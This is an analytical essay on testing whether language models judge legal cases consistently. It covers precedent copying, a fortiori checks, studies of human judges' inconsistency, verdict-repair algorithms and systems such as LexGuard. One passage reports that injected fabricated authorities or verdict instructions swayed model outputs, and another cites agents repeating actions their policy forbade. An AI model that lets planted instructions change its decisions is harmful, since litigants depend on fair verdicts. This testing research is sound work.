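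These scores are weaker evidence of legal understanding than they seem, because a classifier that only counted words and pairs of words in the passages was also nearly perfect. The factors could therefore be identified from wording alone. In one of the models, the best single feature for "the product can be reverse-engineered" was also the best for "the defendant reverse-engineered it". The model may still record the difference elsewhere, but a lawyer would want it tested on passages that differ only on this point. Zhang and Ashley also did not suppress or amplify any feature to see whether the models' answers depend on it.

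Extracting factors from longer descriptions is less reliable. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) tried to reason from past cases that had not been labelled with factors in advance. They used ten factors that bear on credit card applications, such as insufficient income or a stable job, and had a language model write a short story for almost every combination. Each test used ten of these stories as past cases, with invented outcomes, and described a new application as a list of six to ten factors. A past case was relevant only if the new application had all of its factors. The language model judged which past cases were relevant and extracted their factors. A fixed procedure then worked out the decision, starting from a default outcome that stood unless relevant past cases defeated it.

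When the new application had all ten factors, this system reached the right decision in 97% of tests with GPT-4o, compared with 49% for a single prompt that gave the model all the cases and asked for the outcome. With six factors, the single prompt was right in 57% of tests and the system in 35%. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows.

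The design suggests a simpler explanation. An application with all ten factors includes every factor of every past case, so all the past cases are relevant and a tendency to answer "relevant" causes no errors. With six factors, only about one past case in 16 is relevant. The models still tended to call past cases relevant, and each mistake added a false precedent to the procedure. In roughly half of the six-factor tests, no past case was relevant, so always choosing the default outcome would have worked better than the system.

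Even for past cases that were relevant, the models extracted exactly the right factors only about 80% of the time. This is surprisingly low, because Fungwacharakorn and colleagues had kept only stories from which the same prompt had already recovered the right factors once. If a check needs exact lists for two cases and errors in them are independent, both lists would be exact in only about 64% of pairs. GPT-4o is an old model, but a tester can avoid the problem with any model by writing each case from a list of factors and having a lawyer confirm that the text matches the list.

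### Copying an outcome or following a reason

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal and varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, which strongly affected what GPT-4o decided. A good judge would also respond to precedent, but so would a model that only copied the outcome of the most similar earlier case.

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a past case's outcome from the effect of its facts. They paraphrased nine public policies on matters such as refunds, warranties and insurance claims, and wrote requests that were close calls. For the main experiment, they kept 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some of four attempts and refused in others. They gave the model each request along with three past cases, which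 were near-copies of the request with one to five details changed. The changes made the facts support approval in one set of past cases and refusal in the other. The past cases had recorded approvals, recorded refusals or no outcome. The researchers always instructed the model to decide the request by applying the written policy.

In one example, a customer asks for a refund for a computer game because an update removed the online mode that the shop had advertised. The customer has played for three hours, one hour over the limit. The records show three past customers who made the same complaint, but each of their requests had a separate problem, such as 120 hours of play. DeepSeek never approved the new request in six attempts when the records showed that all three past requests had been refused. When Yao and colleagues changed the records to show that the past requests had been approved,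 DeepSeek approved the new one in all six attempts, and one of its written reasons cited "similar past cases".

The table gives DeepSeek's approval rate over all 65 requests. Without any past cases, it approved 55.1%.

| Recorded outcome of the past cases | Past cases' facts support approval | Past cases' facts support refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
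| Refused | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the recorded outcomes of past cases from refusal to approval raised the approval rate by 42 percentage points on average. The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When no outcomes were shown, the approval rate was 26 points lower if the past cases deserved approval than if they deserved refusal. GPT-5.6 Luna showed the same pattern, with effects of 33 points for outcomes and 21 points for facts.

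DeepSeek's behaviour is better explained by two separate tendencies, one to repeat the recorded outcome and one to judge a request more harshly when it appears beside stronger ones, than by a fortiori reasoning. A fortiori reasoning would also make approval most likely when weaker requests had succeeded and least likely when stronger ones had failed, and the approval rates are highest and lowest in those cells. (The comparison is rough, because the changed details need not all favour the same side.) But the gap between the columns is 26 points even when the model saw no outcomes and so had no ruling to reason from, compared with 30 when the past requests succeeded and 23 when they failed.

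The harsher judgment might be correct if the stronger cases reveal a real weakness in the request. To check this, Yao and colleagues had three people judge 40 of the requests from the policy alone. The facts of the past cases shifted DeepSeek's decisions by about 25 points on requests the people approved and by 23 on those they refused. The shift was therefore not just a correction towards the human answers, though both figures are imprecise with so few requests.

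Copying was much stronger when the past cases were near-copies of the request. Changing the outcomes of the three past cases moved approval by 43 points when they were variants of the request itself, but by only 9 points when they were variants of a different request under the same policy. The effect of the facts fell much less, from 29 to 22 points.

This is a problem for consistency checks because a counterfactual case is deliberately almost identical to the original. Suppose a tester asks for a verdict, changes one fact and asks again in the same conversation. The model may treat its first verdict like a recorded outcome and repeat it without considering what changed. Repeating a verdict never breaks an invariance or monotonicity rule, so even without a stable view of the law, the model would look more consistent than it would if it judged the cases in separate conversations.

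It is still uncertain whether models copy their own verdicts in this way. In the one run that tested something similar, DeepSeek decided three clear-cut cases and then a borderline one in the same conversation. It approved the borderline request 9 percentage points less often after three approvals than after three refusals. Copying would have produced the opposite result, but the 95% interval ran from 27 points less often to 5 points more often, so it includes no difference. The earlier cases were also not near-copies of the borderline request, so any copying would probably have been weak. In a different setting, *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) reports that seven models repeated the action taken on an earlier look-alike item when the policy forbade it for the later item.

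A tester can avoid the problem by asking about each case in a new conversation. A system that retrieves its own past rulings to stay consistent cannot do this, and it could also repeat its mistakes. When Yao and colleagues randomly reversed a quarter of the outcomes in a store of past cases, DeepSeek's decisions shifted about 18 points toward the false records. When they reversed the outcomes of the cases most likely to be retrieved, the decisions shifted 40 points. Having a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts reduced both shifts to 10 points or less, but this remedy missed the goal they had set in advance on another measure.

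### Letting a model judge the comparison

When a model decides two similar cases differently and explains why, someone has to judge the explanation. Using a second model would save time. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model graders on a related task. GPT-5.4 analysed freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights under three prompts. Three senior law students and three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) then graded its analyses of 22 cases. The graders compared each step with the Court's reasoning and scored the step's thoroughness from 1 to 5.

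The model graders agreed with one another more than the students did (0.41 versus 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But each model's scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the model graders are consistent but can't replace human ones. If several models share habits, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

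But the students' scores are a poor standard for judging the models. Most were fours and fives, and any two students were usually within a point of each other, so there was little variation for a grader to match. By a rough calculation, even a perfect grader would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of three people who agree this weakly. The study therefore gives little reason to trust model graders, but it doesn't show that they are much worse than a single law student.

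The quality of GPT-5.4's explanations also didn't indicate whether its predictions were correct. Its analyses averaged 4.27 for thoroughness when it predicted the Court's decision correctly and 4.20 when it didn't. It matched the Court's decision in 77% to 82% of cases, depending on the prompt, while always answering "violation" would have matched it in 77%.

GPT-5.4 failed to draw a distinction that decided one Turkish case, in which a prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that these differ from published books, because staff can't reasonably check large numbers of loose pages for hidden messages. A list of legal factors would probably not include this difference, and a grader needs some practical knowledge of prisons to see why it matters. None of the graders in this study had to compare two cases, so it remains unknown how well models judge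 claimed distinctions in real disputes. Until someone tests this, lawyers should make that judgment, and ordinary code can compare the factor lists.

### Testing the a fortiori constraint directly

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether language models' verdicts obey the a fortiori constraint on cases with labelled factors. The bail experiment by Fluri and colleagues comes closest, but it described each case in a few form fields, changed only facts about offences, and gave the model no opposing factors to weigh.

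Such a test would require few resources. A tester could choose three plaintiff factors and three defendant factors from CATO's list and write a short dispute for each of the 64 combinations. The court, the date, the product and the degree of each shared fact should stay the same. A lawyer would confirm that each text contains the intended factors and no others. The model would then decide each case several times, each time in a new conversation that includes no other case. It would have to name either the plaintiff or the defendant as the winner.

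A pair of verdicts is forbidden if the plaintiff wins one case and loses another that is at least as strong for the plaintiff, as in the two conflicting trade-secret decisions that Di Florio and colleagues use as an example. For one case to be at least as strong as another, each of the six factors must be present in both, absent from both, or different in the direction that helps the plaintiff. That gives three possibilities per factor. After subtracting the 64 comparisons of a case with itself, the number of pairs to check is

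$$3^6 - 2^6 = 665.$$

Sixty-four short cases yield 665 checks. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* describes software that can determine whether a set of decided cases is consistent and whether it forces the outcome of a new case. A tester could enter a language model's verdicts in place of court decisions.

The count of forbidden pairs should be compared with a baseline. If a model finds for the plaintiff in a share $p$ of cases without regard to the facts, the expected count is about $665\,p(1-p)$, which is 166 for a coin toss and 106 for a model that finds for the plaintiff 20% of the time. As in the bail test, the tester should report $p$ alongside the count. The number of cases involved is also worth reporting, because one odd verdict can produce many forbidden pairs. If the plaintiff wins 40 of the cases but loses the strongest one, that loss forms a forbidden pair with each of the 40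 wins.

A second experiment could test whether a model follows a precedent for the right reason. The tester would show the model one decided case, state that it is binding, and vary whether the plaintiff won and whether that plaintiff's case was stronger or weaker than the new one. A model that follows the precedent should always find for the new plaintiff if a weaker plaintiff won, and always against if a stronger plaintiff lost. In the other two combinations, the precedent leaves the outcome open. Showing the same precedent without its outcome would reveal how much its facts alone affect the verdict. The results from Yao and colleagues suggest this effect could be large.

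The tester should also repeat this with precedents that have the same legal factors but involve a different product, industry and set of people. The constraint applies just as strictly to these, but a model would probably copy from them much less. If a model follows a precedent only when the new case reads almost the same, it is probably responding to the resemblance rather than to the legal reason.

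## How consistent human judges are

A court deciding whether to use a language model needs to know how consistent the model is compared with the court's judges. Researchers can't test judges the way they test models, because a judge who refused someone bail yesterday will remember it when the same file comes back today with one more conviction. Instead, they have looked for inconsistency in records of real decisions or had many judges each decide the same case once.

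### Virtual judges for seven regions

*Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) took the first approach, using 2.6 million Chinese criminal cases. Chinese criminal law is national, so in principle the same theft should bring the same sentence everywhere. Ideally, judges from each region would independently sentence the same defendants. Wang and colleagues considered this unrealistic, so they trained a separate model on each region's past cases and had each model sentence the same defendants.

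To calculate their Legal Inconsistency Coefficient, they divide the cases into $K$ groups of equal size, for example by region. They train one model per group to predict the length of a prison sentence from a description of the facts. Each of these "virtual judges" then predicts a sentence for every test case, including those from other groups. Let $f_i(x)$ be the prediction of virtual judge $i$ for case $x$, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the real sentences in the test group. They rescale each prediction and take the standard deviation of the $K$ rescaled predictions as the disagreement on that case:

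$$F_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad S(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(F_i(x) - \bar{F}(x)\right)^2}$$

Here $\bar{F}(x)$ is the average of the rescaled predictions. The coefficient is the average of $S(x)$ over all test cases. Suppose two virtual judges predict six and nine months for the same thief, and real theft sentences have a standard deviation of ten months. Each prediction is 1.5 months from their average, so the disagreement is 1.5/10, or 0.15.

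To check the measure, Wang and colleagues gave every group the same cases and altered the sentences by controlled amounts. The coefficient rose with the size of the alterations (correlation of at least 0.94). However, it was above zero even when the groups had identical sentences, because separately trained models never agree perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore also split one region's cases into seven random groups to measure how much disagreement arises without regional differences.

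| Crime | Seven regions | One region, split at random into seven | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Traffic offence | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |

Regional differences seem to explain most of the disagreement about traffic offences but much less of the disagreement about fraud. Some of the regional variation is lawful, since China lets each province set, within national limits, how much a thief must steal before heavier penalties apply.

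Wang and colleagues conclude that gender matters much less than region. Region probably does matter more, but the table exaggerates the gap. A standard deviation calculated this way tends to be smaller for two groups than for seven, by over a third if the predictions are equally scattered. Correcting for this leaves the regional scores higher for all nine crimes, but only slightly for theft and intentional injury. Wang and colleagues also didn't compare the gender split with a random one. If the training sets were of similar size, splitting the fraud or drug trafficking cases into two random halves would have produced about as much disagreement as splitting them by gender did.

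They also report that courts sentence serious crimes more consistently than minor ones. This may be partly an artefact of the rescaling. Sentences for minor crimes fall within a narrow range, so $\sigma$ is small and a one-month disagreement counts for more.

Another experiment makes the size of the regional effect uncertain. Wang and colleagues used cases from all regions to train the part of the model that reads the facts, and trained only the last step separately for each region. For theft, the coefficient fell from 0.376 to 0.056, and the average prediction error fell from 6.7 to 5.2 months. They present this as a way to remove bias from a model, but since the predictions also became more accurate, much of the original disagreement may have come from models that had too few cases to learn from. With other model designs, the coefficient for theft fell less, in one case to 0.194.

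### Whether it helps to know the judge

Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, looked at individual judges instead of regions. He studied rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate, a question on which French law gives judges unusual freedom. The Civil Code lists considerations such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities, but doesn't specify how to weigh them. He collected 18,937 rulings from 10,306 cases, covering all 36 French courts of appeal from 2007 to 2017. About 67% placed the child with the mother, 22% with the father and 10% with both in turn.

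Zambrano trained conventional classifiers to predict case outcomes from facts extracted by a language model. "Specialist" classifiers were each trained on one judge's rulings, and "generalist" classifiers on the rulings of many judges. The best specialists reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the generalist, even though the generalists had 20 to 100 times as much data. If judges were interchangeable, the generalists should have done at least as well. The specialists also did not perform well on other judges' cases.

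The ten-point gap is an upper estimate of the judge's influence, because it compares the best of many specialist models with a general one. A judge can also be easy to predict because most of her cases are alike. Fathers won in 16% of rulings from Paris and 26% of those from Caen, but families, jobs and housing may differ between the two places, so a father from Paris might not have done better in Caen. Comparing judges of the same court who receive their cases at random would rule out most of these explanations.

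### Why records cannot replace an experiment

A tester can give a model two prompts that differ in only one sentence, but no two real cases on record are that alike. Wang and colleagues introduce their paper with two thieves who each stole a phone worth 4,000 yuan. One got six months and the other, in a different region, got nine. But the second thief was working in the restaurant where he stole the phone from a customer's jacket, which a court might reasonably regard as worse.

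Virtual judges only partly avoid this problem. They are all given the same test case, but they were trained on different cases, so a difference between them may reflect the defendants in two regions rather than the judges. The facts also usually come from a judgment, whose writer already knew the outcome. A judge who has decided to be lenient may describe a theft more mildly than a colleague would, which makes the sentence look more predictable from the facts than it was.

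Zambrano agrees that giving judges identical files would settle how consistent they are, but says that recruiting judges has proven impractical and that they tend to take offence. A few researchers in the United States have run such studies with small numbers of judges.

### The same appeal and the same accident

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave federal judges a real war crimes appeal and varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's characteristics. The study had only 32 judges, so the difference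 comes to about seven judges in a group of 16.

Posner and Saran later gave this appeal to GPT-4o. The model's decisions followed the precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, as law students' decisions had in the same experiment. Attempts to make the model decide more like the judges through prompting failed.

A second experiment had a clearer legal answer. Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges which state's law governed a car accident. The choice could determine whether a cap on damages applied. They varied three things, which made eight versions:

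- The court was in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened, or in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took the latter to be the state where both parties lived.
- The accident happened in Kansas or in Nebraska.
- The materials made either the plaintiff or the defendant more sympathetic.

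Each judge had 50 minutes to decide one version of the case. In the published abstract, Klerman and Spamann report "at best weak evidence" that the law influenced the decisions or that Wyoming's rule constrained judges more than South Dakota's open standard. They found no effect of sympathy. In their 2021 draft, they had called the evidence about rules stronger and noted that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

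In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with GPT-5 and other models. The table gives the rates that the Czech magazine Computertrends reported in *AI jako soudce*.

| Decision maker | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| 61 federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

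With so few judges, their true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 64%. The rate also measures departures from the law, which are not the same as inconsistency. If every judge had applied the law of the place of the accident in both states, they would all have been right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, scoring about 50% while agreeing completely. This seems to have happened in part. In a summary posted by Lutzi (2023) on the blog Conflict of Laws, Klerman and Spamann write that judges in South Dakota tended to decide by the older, Wyoming-style rule. But even under the clear rule, decisions were less predictable than Klerman and Spamann had expected.

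The same pattern could explain the 50% scores of the two weakest models. According to a detailed French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, all the judges followed the law in two of the eight versions, both set in Wyoming, and GPT-5 did so in all eight. The original study had been public for years when OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model's training data may have included it.

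Katz and Zamir (2026) made a broader comparison in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, with about 50,000 decisions in six experiments. Decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash varied far less than those by laypeople and legal professionals. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that GPT-4o changed its verdict on 43% of their questions, but they had chosen appeals that split the judges and had balanced the arguments. A model's answers have less room to vary in a short scenario with a clear rule.

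Comparing one model with many people also favours the model, because people differ in their views while repeated calls to GPT-4o all go to the same system. The spread between models in the car accident experiment, from 50% to 100%, is closer to the variation among judges. Litigants would face that spread if courts chose different models.

### Whether the law should be uniform

Wang and colleagues argue that judging similar cases differently violates equality before the law, so a model should not be used in a real legal system until its designers have reduced this inconsistency. Their position is stronger because models are easy to test. At 50 minutes per case, a judge would need about 53 hours to decide 64 versions of one dispute, and would remember earlier versions while deciding later ones. A model can decide all 64 many times in an afternoon. People may have to tolerate inconsistency in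 judges that nobody can measure, but it is harder to excuse a court for using a model without testing it for inconsistency.

Posner and Saran think the models' uniformity may be a fault. In *Silicon Formalism*, they count every departure from the law as an error but warn that an open standard gives judges discretion, so some of the "errors" may be deliberate attempts to avoid an unjust result. In an earlier paper, quoted by the US bankruptcy judge Norton (2025), they call the apparent weakness of human judges a strength because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They also argue in that paper that because GPT-4o decided as students did, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

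The argument from students is weak because inexperienced people can still be right about a particular point. Here the point was whether sympathy for a defendant should affect an appeal on a question of law. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner objected that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. The same objection applies to people, since the judges in the war crimes experiment did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

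Katz and Zamir's evidence of rigidity is more troubling. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the particular case. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the law. Prompting them to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than people. If a sentence in the prompt can switch a model from one extreme to the other, its uniformity depends on whoever writes the prompt, who would exercise much of the discretion the law gives judges.

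### Which checks survive discretion

If the law permits two outcomes, two judges may properly choose differently. A tester therefore can't treat a model's disagreement with a judge, or with another model, as proof of error. The tester also can't mark each verdict against one reading of an open standard, as the car accident experiment did in South Dakota. Checks based on a list of factors are also less reliable under a standard such as the best interests of the child, because a judge may consider facts that no list includes. Two cases with the same listed factors may then rightly end differently, so the tester has to keep the rest of the text the same as well.

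The rule that a worse criminal record must not help a defendant still holds when judges disagree. One judge may think five convictions are too many and another may think they hardly matter, but neither view makes a sixth conviction a reason for release. Rewording checks also remain valid, because no legal standard makes a decision depend on the choice of synonym. The a fortiori constraint holds too, provided that the precedent binds the court and no difference in the new case favours the other side.

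These rules apply to each decision maker separately. Suppose half of a court's judges release defendants with up to two convictions and the other half release those with up to six. Each judge follows the bail rule perfectly. But if the court assigns a judge at random to each of two defendants, one with four convictions and one with five, there is a 25% chance that only the one with five goes free, the same as if a judge tossed a coin for each defendant. A fair comparison would therefore be between a single model and a single judge, or between a court that uses the model and a court that doesn't.

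It is less clear whether discretion justifies one model giving different answers to an identical case. Courts accept such differences between judges because cases have to be divided among different people, but that reason doesn't apply to a court that uses one model for every case. But if a model always gives the same answer to an evenly balanced dispute, every litigant on one side will lose. Posner said in his lecture that he would rather leave such close calls to a person than to a language model, because people could then argue about the decision.

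A rigid model can pass every remaining check, just as a model that always refuses bail passes the bail rule. For example, a court may be allowed to accept a late filing for good cause, while a model rejects every late filing. To detect this, the tester has to add an excuse so strong that no reasonable judge could reject it, and require the model's verdict to change.

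## Finding and correcting the wrong judgment

After finding a violation, a tester knows that at least one of the model's verdicts is wrong but not which one. Suppose the model decides four trade-secret disputes that differ only in the facts below.

| Case | Facts for the plaintiff | Facts for the defendant | Model's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | deception | disclosure to outsiders, reverse engineering possible | plaintiff |
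| B | deception, security measures | disclosure to outsiders, reverse engineering possible | defendant |
| C | deception, confidentiality agreement | disclosure to outsiders | defendant |
| D | deception | reverse engineering possible | defendant |

Cases B, C and D are each at least as strong for the plaintiff as A, so the plaintiff's win in A conflicts with all three losses.

The tester could ask a lawyer to decide the cases, starting with A. If the plaintiff should win A, the result model requires a win in the other three, so one review exposes three errors. If the defendant should win A, the language model's verdict in A was wrong and correcting it removes the conflict, although the language model could still have been wrong about B, C and D. Starting with B is less efficient, because if the plaintiff should win B, the conflicts between A and the other two cases remain. The lawyer may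 also think that a reasonable judge could decide A either way. Then no single verdict is the mistake, and the court has to choose a policy and apply it to all four cases.

If no lawyer is available, the tester can withhold all four verdicts, though three of them may be correct. When only one of the cases is real and the others are counterfactual copies, only one of the withheld verdicts was needed, and a judge would decide that case without the model. But a court that makes more comparisons will withhold more verdicts. If chance alone produced a conflict in 1% of comparisons, a court that ran 50 independent comparisons per case would withhold the verdict in about 39% of its cases.

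The tester can also ask the model about more cases, preferably easy ones. For example, if the defendant deceived the plaintiff and no fact favours the defendant, almost any lawyer would expect the plaintiff to win. A model that finds for the defendant in such a case probably gives deception too little weight, which makes its verdicts in B, C and D suspect.

Without such evidence, it is tempting to go by numbers. Withdrawing the verdict in A restores consistency with one change, while keeping it means withdrawing three others. Suppose the model errs independently in 10% of cases, and that before seeing its verdicts we thought it equally likely that the plaintiff should win all four cases or none. A single error in A is then 81 times as likely as errors in the other three:

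$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9^3}{0.9 \times 0.1^3} = 81.$$

But one misunderstanding can make several verdicts wrong. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the model undervalues deception, and such a model wrongly favours the defendant in nine out of ten of these cases, the odds fall below 10 to 1. Courts also resolve conflicts between precedents by looking at which court decided each one and when, under the rules that Di Florio and colleagues describe, rather than by counting precedents. If a binding precedent gave the plaintiff a win on the facts of A, the three defendant verdicts would be wrong.

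A system that has to stay consistent with its own past verdicts may never correct an early mistake. According to *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022), a new decision respects the earlier ones if adding it keeps the whole set consistent. Under this rule, a model that first decides A for the plaintiff must then find for the plaintiff in B, C and D, but if it first decides B for the defendant, it must find for the defendant in A.

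### The fewest verdicts to withdraw

A computer can quickly find the smallest set of verdicts to withdraw, even when dozens conflict and a tester couldn't find it by eye. This follows from the result model and a standard theorem about graphs, but nobody seems to have tried the method on a language model's legal verdicts.

A violation of the a fortiori constraint requires the same side to win one case and lose another, so every conflict is between a verdict for the plaintiff and a verdict for the defendant.

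Write the plaintiff verdicts in one column and the defendant verdicts in another, and draw a line between any two that conflict. Every line runs between the columns. To restore consistency, the tester has to withdraw at least one of the two verdicts on every line. Now choose as many lines as possible without using any verdict twice, which mathematicians call a maximum matching. Each of these lines requires a separate withdrawal, so the tester must withdraw at least as many verdicts as there are lines in the matching. By Kőnig's theorem, that number is also enough whenever all the lines run between two columns:

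$$\text{fewest withdrawals} = \text{largest number of conflicts with no verdict in common}.$$

Standard algorithms efficiently find the matching and a smallest set of verdicts to withdraw, even for thousands of verdicts. In the example above, all three conflicts involve A, so the matching has one line and withdrawing A is enough. If a single odd verdict produces 40 forbidden pairs, withdrawing that verdict resolves all of them.

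The matching also gives a minimum number of errors, assuming that each case has a correct answer. Each conflict in the matching contains at least one wrong verdict, and no verdict appears in more than one conflict. If a model's 64 verdicts contain nine such conflicts, at least nine verdicts are wrong and the model's accuracy is at most 55/64, or about 86%. A tester can report this limit without knowing the correct answer to any of the cases.

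It is less clear which nine are wrong. Each verdict in a smallest set must conflict with a verdict outside it, since otherwise the tester could restore it and have a smaller set. The remaining verdicts therefore require the opposite outcome in every withdrawn case. For example, if the tester withdraws the plaintiff's win in A, the defendant's win in B means that the defendant must also win A. An automatic repair would thus reverse the verdict in A even if it was the only correct one of the four.

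There can also be several smallest sets of verdicts to withdraw. If two plaintiff verdicts each conflict with the same two defendant verdicts, withdrawing either pair removes the conflicts. The tester could ask about each case 20 times and prefer to withdraw verdicts that the model gave in only 11 or 12 calls, although a model can give the same wrong answer all 20 times. A related algorithm can weight verdicts by how often the model gave them, and a binding precedent can have a weight so large that the algorithm never withdraws it.

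The shortcut fails when the judgments can't be sorted into two columns with every conflict running between them. Suppose a model reads three wordings of the same theft and imposes sentences of six, nine and twelve months. Each sentence conflicts with the other two, so the tester has to withdraw two of them. But the matching has only one line, because any two of the conflicts share a sentence.

### Checking each case against the statute

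A system needs a representation of the law itself to identify which verdicts depart from it, because comparing verdicts with one another can't show this. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents LexGuard, a system with such a representation for Chinese criminal law.

A language model first helps translate statutes and official interpretations into formal conditions. Each article has conditions for its general scope, such as who acted and what they did. Each clause adds conditions on intent, harm, causation, amounts and exceptions, and sets a sentencing range that applies if they all hold. In one schematic example, the clause for ordinary circumstances allows up to 36 months, and the clause for serious circumstances allows more than 36 and up to 120. LexGuard's designers check the rules for contradictions and for conditions that are too broad, then test them on known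 cases.

Two language-model agents then read the case. The prosecution agent looks for facts that support liability, and the defence agent looks for missing elements, exceptions and other interpretations. Each links its facts to passages in the text and proposes provisions that might apply. The agents also debate provisions that are easy to confuse, such as those on theft and fraud.

Finally, LexGuard passes the facts and the formal conditions to Z3, a solver that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together. The solver discards provisions whose conditions the facts don't meet. If several remain, priority rules determine which one applies; for example, a specific provision takes precedence over a general one. If the agents' facts or proposals contradict each other, the solver identifies the facts and conditions that clash, and the system returns to the text to correct them.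 These details make an error much easier to locate than knowing only that two verdicts conflict.

Chen and colleagues compared LexGuard with GPT-5.2, the language model it runs on. The first six rows of the table come from real judgments, which the researchers scored by case or by individual defendant. General provisions cover matters such as surrender and repeat offending.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | LexGuard |
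|---|---|---|
| Offence provisions, by case (F1) | 75.5% | 79.0% |
| Offence provisions, by defendant (F1) | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| General provisions, by case (F1) | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| General provisions, by defendant (F1) | 39.1% | 45.5% |
| Typical sentencing error, by case | 14.5 months | 12.7 months |
| Typical sentencing error, by defendant | 28.5 months | 23.0 months |
| Exactly the right choice among similar provisions | 58.6% | 88.7% |

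In a test on altered facts, LexGuard also scored higher than GPT-5.2 alone at updating the provisions after a material change (0.84 versus 0.74).

Chen and colleagues removed the solver to measure its contribution. The F1 score for offence provisions fell from 79.0% to 61.0%, below the score of GPT-5.2 alone. This 18-point drop may overstate what the solver adds to a language model, because the other parts of LexGuard were designed to work with a solver and may work poorly without one. GPT-5.2 alone scores 69.9% in this comparison but 75.5% in the main one, with no explanation in the paper. LexGuard's advantage over it is therefore about nine points or about three and a half, depending on which score is used.

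On average, LexGuard makes about ten calls to the language model per case, takes 107 seconds and costs eight cents. That is cheap for a court, but testing 64 versions of a dispute 20 times each would cost around $105 and take 38 hours if the runs were done one after another.

The solver's formal conditions leave out legally irrelevant attributes, so two cases that differ only in the defendant's ethnicity must get the same provisions if the agents extract the same facts from both. But the solver cannot guarantee that the agents will do so, because they read the whole text, and an irrelevant detail can change what they extract. When Chen and colleagues added fabricated authorities or instructions to reach a particular verdict, LexGuard's answer stayed the same in only 26% of cases, though this was far better than the 6% for GPT-5.2 alone.

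The solver also checks each case separately, so monotonicity checks between cases are still necessary. In LexGuard's formal rules, an aggravating fact raises the minimum sentence. Suppose it changes the permitted range from 0 to 36 months to 6 to 36 months. The system could then impose 30 months without the aggravating fact and 12 months with it, and the solver would accept both sentences.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LexGuard covers only statutory rules, not case law or open standards, and assumes that each provision has one definite reading. So it can't yet help with a trade-secret dispute that depends on precedent or a custody dispute that depends on the best interests of a child.

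### Rewarding consistency during training

A developer can also train a model to be consistent instead of correcting its verdicts afterwards. *JPO* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Juris Policy Optimization, also for Chinese criminal cases. It rewards consistency between the steps of one judgment, not between verdicts in related cases.

In the first stage, a larger model writes an explanation for each training case in four steps: the facts, the applicable articles, the charge and the sentence. The smaller model learns to imitate these explanations. In the second stage, the smaller model writes its own judgments and receives a reward for each. The reward is based 75% on accuracy, about 19% on consistency and about 6% on whether all four steps are present.

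The consistency score averages three parts. The first uses a simple statistical model to estimate how well the facts support the cited articles. The second uses a table that records whether each article governs each charge directly, indirectly or not at all. The third compares the sentence with past sentences for the same charge.

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. A sentence that is 20% too long or too short scores about 0.55.

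| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles (F1) | 0.618 | 0.893 | 0.937 |
| Charges (F1) | 0.573 | 0.871 | 0.928 |
| Sentence score | 0.211 | 0.422 | 0.551 |
| Consistency between steps | 0.267 | 0.681 | 0.806 |
| Correct response to an edited fact | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.83 |

Consistency between steps was part of the reward, so its improvement is unsurprising. To test the effect of this part of the reward, Kang and colleagues trained a smaller model without it. That model scored 0.682 instead of 0.791 on consistency and 0.481 instead of 0.536 on sentences. Its scores for articles and charges fell by only about 0.01. Training on consistency therefore seems to have made the sentences more accurate too.

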